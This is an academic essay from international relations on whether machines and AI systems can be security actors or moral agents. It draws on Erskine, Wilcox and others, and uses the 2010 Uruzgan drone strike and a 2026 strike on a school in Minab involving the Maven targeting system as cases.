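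Schwarz writes about authority, but people can protect something without obeying it, as they do with coral reefs. Still, a commander who regards the machine as the reliable part of a unit has a reason to value it above the soldiers. This danger is greatest when people protect machines as assets, because an asset's worth depends on its performance, and Schwarz thinks humans will always rate poorly by that standard. Mitchell's argument about worlds carries less of this danger because it doesn't rank anything by performance.

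Schwarz also suspects that concepts such as security and ethics lose any clear referent once people try to think beyond the human. Meacham goes further and doubts that anyone can say anything about security without a human subject. He argues that nations depend on subjects who speak, remember and identify with them, and that politics is the life such subjects share.

Meacham has a point that only people discuss security, but it doesn't follow that they can only discuss securing themselves. People can debate how to protect a wetland without the wetland taking part, and Meacham accepts that they may make claims on behalf of animals, plants and bacteria that equal or outweigh human claims. His argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI agent as a referent, though people would have to do the securing.

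Carolin Kaltofen has the opposite complaint, that posthumanists in IR aren't posthuman enough. In E-IR's *The Spectrum of Critical Humanism(s)*, she reviews six ways of criticising the human, from Marx's historical materialism to philosophies of objects, and concludes that posthumanism in IR "is in fact weak anthropocentrism", a phrase she takes from Mitchell. Even the cyborg is "humanism 2.0" to her, because it starts with a human and adds improvements. Scholars who defend an ecosystem because people's health depends on it are making a humanist argument. She finds that the field lacks an account of international politics based on a clearly posthuman form of life.

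Mitchell has openly defended weak anthropocentrism and can accept most of this. In the introduction to Eroukhmanoff and Harker's volume, Matt McDonald and Mitchell note that none of its contributors wants to reject anthropocentrism entirely. To that extent, the dispute is about who deserves the name "posthuman". But Kaltofen's point matters for AI agents. If values always come from people, then protecting an agent for its own sake means only that people have decided to value it apart from its uses, as they do with old ships and teddy bears. An agent that could suffer would have a stronger claim to protection, which would hold even if nobody had noticed it.

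Mitchell's general reply, in the E-IR chapter, is that "a wide space of relations" lies between eliminating the human and returning to unreflective humanism. People in this space accept that they see the world as humans, and they think about how being counted as human affects their dealings with everything else. This partly answers Schwarz and Meacham, since it keeps people who can take responsibility for what they protect. But the space is wide enough to include both people who would protect AI agents as members of a world and people who never would.

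Mitchell also warns that extending security beyond the human can harm the things it is extended to. Some conservation schemes have turned biodiversity into financial instruments, including "biodiversity derivatives", and Mitchell thinks that attempts to manage extinction in this way condemn living things to "survival mode". To secure an AI agent, people would have to restrict access to it, monitor it and decide who may alter it. Those measures would suit the owner of a valuable asset, but they could be good or bad for the agent itself only if it has interests, which writers on posthuman security have not tried to show.

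## Whether machines and AI systems are security actors

An AI system could shape security even if nobody owed it protection. IR scholars who call machines actors rarely claim that the machines have minds. In *How (not) to talk about technology*, Leese and Hoijtink (2019) describe technologies as political agents because they affect political action, and deny that this requires volition or free will. For them, agency arises when people and equipment work together, so neither has it beforehand. A military drone, for instance, needs a team on the ground to operate and supervise it.

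The strongest case for treating machines as security actors is that some of them affect whom their users regard as an enemy, as well as helping users get what they want. IR scholars have long accepted that technology matters, but accounts like Ogburn's treat it as a means to goals a state already has. In 1949 he wrote that steam power had helped to make Britain the leading power of the nineteenth century.

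### How a convoy became a target

In *Embodying Algorithmic War* (2017), Lauren Wilcox argues that drone warfare turns the people under surveillance into bodies that others feel entitled to kill, and that algorithmic, visual and affective processes contribute to this. The algorithmic process is the search through data for patterns that suggest a threat. The visual process is the interpretation of what appears on a screen, and the affective process is the influence of feelings such as fear, loyalty and excitement. Wilcox develops the argument from the transcript of an American drone crew's conversation before and after an air strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010.

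Early that morning, more than thirty civilians were travelling in three vehicles through an area where US special forces were searching the village of Khod. A Predator drone controlled by a crew in Nevada followed them for several hours. According to the geographer Derek Gregory's *Eyes in the sky*, published on Geographical Imaginations, the commander on the ground concluded that the vehicles were a Taliban convoy that threatened his men and called in two helicopters, which fired on them. No fighting had started. The vehicles were moving away from Khod, but the Americans took this for a tactical manoeuvre.

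After the missiles hit, a drone crew member asked whether the people on the ground were wearing burqas. The sensor operator thought they were, but the pilot replied that the crew had already identified everyone as male. About 15 minutes later, the crew's intelligence coordinator reported seeing women and children.

Sources disagree about how many people died. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" dead and 12 injured. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports both the American figure of 23 and the Afghan cabinet's 27, which included four women and a child. Gregory puts the number at 15 or 16. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011), citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, puts it between 15 and 23.

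The visual and affective processes are clear in this case. The crew saw small figures on a screen and had a ready-made label for them, "military-aged males". The lead helicopter pilot knew the special forces team, believed they were about to come under attack and wanted to help. The commander had warned headquarters early on that his troops might soon be in a fight, so that aircraft would be ready. Military investigators found that this warning created "a false sense of urgency".

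Gregory sees little sign that algorithms or harvested data played any part in the Uruzgan strike. The crew relied on watching and talking to decide that the vehicles' movements fitted a hostile pattern. The strike is therefore better evidence for Wilcox's claims about images and feelings than for the claim about algorithms.

Many of the analysts in Florida and staff at an operations centre in Kandahar who watched the same video feed doubted that the vehicles were a legitimate target, so the video did not force viewers to see an enemy, either. The Kandahar staff consulted a military lawyer and agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside. The drone never fired, but it was still an actant because it made a difference. It allowed a crew on the other side of the world to form a judgement from poor images and pass it to a commander who, according to U.S. Forces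 Afghanistan, did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

Case studies like this can show how people and equipment produced an outcome, including parts nobody intended. They cannot show that a machine has purposes, because the story would be the same if the drone had none. A single case also cannot show that the outcome depended on the drone. Soldiers mistook civilians for fighters long before drones existed, so to test that, a researcher would have to compare Uruzgan with similar encounters in which nobody was watching from the air.

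### Databases that sort and databases that fail

Georgios Glouftsios studies the databases the European Union uses to control its borders. One of them, the Visa Information System, stores the fingerprints and photographs of visa applicants. It connects authorities that previously had little contact, and makes it easier to trace travellers and harder for migrants to get around controls. Officials who consult it may treat an applicant differently because of something a colleague in another country entered years earlier.

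These databases also go wrong. In *Controlling the Schengen Information System (SIS II)*, Bellanova and Glouftsios study the EU's largest data infrastructure for police cooperation and border control. National authorities use it to share information about people and objects, but the study finds that it does not always perform as its designers expected. Glouftsios (2020), in *Governing border security infrastructures*, calls such systems "unruly, unstable and failing". Staff at eu-LISA, the EU agency responsible for them, have to correct faults, anticipate new ones and adapt the systems to newer technology and border guards' needs. In a short account of the same research, PRIO's *Governing Border Security Infrastructures*, Glouftsios asks what it takes to turn these systems into "docile machines".

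Database failures are better evidence that databases act than their sorting of travellers is. When a database sorts travellers by its rules, it is reasonable to say that the officials who wrote the rules did the sorting. A breakdown has effects that nobody chose. If the system failed at a busy crossing, the guards would have to hold everyone up or let people through unchecked, and a wanted man might walk past them. But a flood could close the crossing too, so a machine's departure from its designers' intentions does not show that it has intentions of its own.

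### AI as an actant and as an apparatus

Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, applies this reasoning to AI. Designers build assumptions into a system before anyone uses it. The designers of a cash machine, for example, assume that customers can see the screen, read it and remember a number. Slavina argues that designers of AI systems likewise make political choices when they select training data or decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

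Slavina is mainly interested in decision-support systems, which gather information and advise people. An early example comes from the IR scholar Kiggins. During the Cold War, a Soviet computer rated the country's security against a score of 100 for the United States. Soviet leaders felt safe from nuclear war as long as the Soviet score was 60 or 70. When the computer produced a score of 45, they became seriously alarmed. The score changed how vulnerable they thought they were, even though the computer had no view about the Americans.

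NATO tested a more recent system, ANTICIPE, during a military exercise. It combines reports and sensor data, looks for faint signs of trouble and sends commanders colour-coded alerts, in which red means they face a major decision. A red alert resembles a securitising move because it presents something as a threat, but it follows a procedure people set up in advance and contains no demand to break the normal rules.

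Kiggins wants scholars to give AI systems that make delegated decisions the same theoretical status as individuals and states. Slavina quotes this approvingly but is more careful, saying that calling a system an actant does not attribute political intent or responsibility to it. Slavina also identifies a weakness in actor-network theory. A military command might use a system for speed, while a diplomatic agency with the same system insists on being able to challenge its results. Actor-network theorists can describe both arrangements but have trouble explaining the difference, which comes from what the people in each organisation value.

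In *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, Braun and Zanotti (2026) describe AI as an apparatus and reject the idea that it is a "thing". "Apparatus" is a term from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad for an arrangement of equipment and practices that helps to create the distinctions it seems only to record. In their example, someone gives a language model the beginning of a sentence about why a government introduced emergency border controls. The model, which has not investigated the border, may continue with words like "security", "migration" or "threat" because those words often appear together in the text it learned from. If officials and journalists rely on its answer, the association between migration and threat becomes a little stronger, and later models may learn from what those officials and journalists write.

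Braun and Zanotti trace this way of handling language back to the Greek alphabet, which divided speech into small units that people could recombine. They do not claim that language models descend technically from the alphabet, and the comparison explains little about why models behave as they do. Their point about regulation is more useful. They argue that by sorting AI systems into levels of risk, EU regulators help decide what counts as harm and who counts as responsible. They want regulators to keep such categories open to revision and to involve citizens in revising them.

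Braun and Zanotti's argument also makes it hard to call AI an actor, because without a bounded thing it is hard to say what acted. Someone investigating an accident needs to know which version of which system was running, what information it received and who had approved its use. They do tell people to ask who owns AI systems and who benefits from them, but answering those questions usually means identifying a particular system.

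Neither account deals adequately with AI agents. Braun and Zanotti consider only models that generate text and images, and Slavina's main examples are systems that advise people, who then act. Suppose an AI agent maintained a border database. It might find duplicate records, write a program to merge them, test the program and change its plan when the test failed. Slavina's method would reveal the assumptions its designers built in, but the agent would also set intermediate goals that no designer had written down. Braun and Zanotti could describe how each step came from patterns in earlier text, but they say much less about what happens when a system's actions change the situation it faces next.

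Slavina comes closer to this problem when discussing the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes technologies that control other technologies and may leave people out altogether. This description fits the maintenance agent well. But it concerns the agent's position between other machines, which the agent could occupy with or without purposes of its own.

### What moral agency requires

Toni Erskine, an IR theorist who works on ethics, argued in 2024 that AI systems were tools of the people and states that used them. She based this on her view that a moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its actions and their probable consequences, evaluate its reasons, and act accordingly. She doesn't require consciousness, since she counts most states and many companies as moral agents, and they aren't conscious.

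An organisation can do all this through its procedures. Erskine requires it to have an identity beyond those of its members and a way of making decisions that may differ from what some or all of them want. It must also be able to carry them out, persist over time and conceive of itself as a unit. NATO can qualify, but the G7 cannot because it has no formal structure for making decisions as a body, so responsibility for what it does falls on its member states.

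The main obstacle to counting machines as security actors is that they lack what Erskine calls reflexive autonomy. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and attack a target by itself, but it only reacts. To be responsible for an attack, a machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise the code that guides it, and to choose differently for reasons of its own. Until it can, its plans are those of its engineers and operators. Erskine points out that it is therefore nearly incoherent to hope for weapons that are both fully autonomous and certain to obey the laws of war, because a machine that could choose for itself could choose to break them.

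AI agents have since become much better at revising plans and rewriting software, which brings them closer to meeting the wording of this test. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to evaluate and revise their answers using a written "constitution". Braun and Zanotti describe this as an attempt to cultivate judgement but note that the company largely selects the principles. Correcting an answer to fit a principle is different from reconsidering the principle. Erskine requires that a machine be able to change its values for its own reasons. She cannot reasonably require that those values have no outside source, since people also get their first principles from others. Good performance at a long task doesn't show that a machine can change its values in this way.

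Something can be an actor in the actant sense and bear no responsibility. The actants in Uruzgan were whatever changed the outcome, but only those who could have understood what they ought to do and done it could be to blame. The American general in charge, Stanley McChrystal, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. Reprimanding the drone would have been pointless, since it could not have understood what it had done wrong. People can also be responsible for failing to act. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan, the command posts were at fault because they failed to analyse the situation and tell the commander that the vehicles were not a threat.

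Erskine worries that people who mistake machines for moral agents will feel less responsible. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun, can identify and shoot targets by itself, but its makers require a human operator to enter a password and authorise each shot. This safeguard does very little if the operator approves whatever the machine selects. Elke Schwarz is also concerned about people who defer to machines, but she mainly criticises the belief that humans are the weak link. Erskine's concern applies even to an operator who does not hold that belief but feels that the decision was not really his.

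People can misjudge even simple machines. Erskine recounts the test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another until it was dragging itself along on the last one, and the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. If an officer can believe that such a simple machine suffers, others may well believe that a much cleverer one exercises judgement.

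None of this refutes Wilcox, because tracing what equipment does can reveal more people who are responsible. People designed the drone's display, trained its crew, and decided what counted as suspicious movement. Erskine also denies that responsibility has to shrink when several people share it. But it is a mistake to assign any of it to something that cannot be responsible.

### The preference for activity

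A different criticism, made in a 2025 article on new materialism and whiteness, is that this literature still values activity over passivity. Humanists gave human beings a special place because humans act and reason. New materialists try to give things a place by showing that things act too, so they still treat activity as the reason something matters.

The people in the Uruzgan vehicles show why this is a problem. They were actants, since the way they drove helped convince the Americans that they were hostile. But describing them as participants in producing a target is grotesque, because the most important fact about them is what other people did to them. Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations, quotes the legal scholar Christiane Wilke, who objects that people under drones have to keep proving that they are civilians to observers they cannot see. A survivor of the strike asked how the Americans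 could have failed to identify them.

The criticism weakens any suggestion that AI agents deserve more concern as they become more active, but it doesn't rule out that machines are actors.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war.

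The role of AI in the school strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

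Wilcox and Erskine wrote before the war, so applying their arguments to it is an inference. A researcher following Wilcox would ask how the school came to be on a target list, what the people who approved it saw, and how much pressure they were under. A thousand targets in a day averages one every minute and a half, but that rate does not measure how long anyone spent on the school, because many people may have been working at once and some targets may have been chosen much earlier.

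If the allegation about outdated intelligence is true, Maven could have made a difference without malfunctioning, because software that works as designed can still pass on an old record and make it look current. Palantir could therefore be right that its software was not at fault, even if the software was an actant in the deaths. It was an actant only if it played a part in selecting the school.

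On Erskine's view, neither finding would make Maven or Claude responsible. The allegation of overreliance on AI is against people and institutions, who would have to answer for trusting the system, ignoring any warnings and failing to check whether the building was a school. As organisations, Palantir and Anthropic could also bear responsibility for what they knew and did, but the public evidence does not establish that either was to blame.
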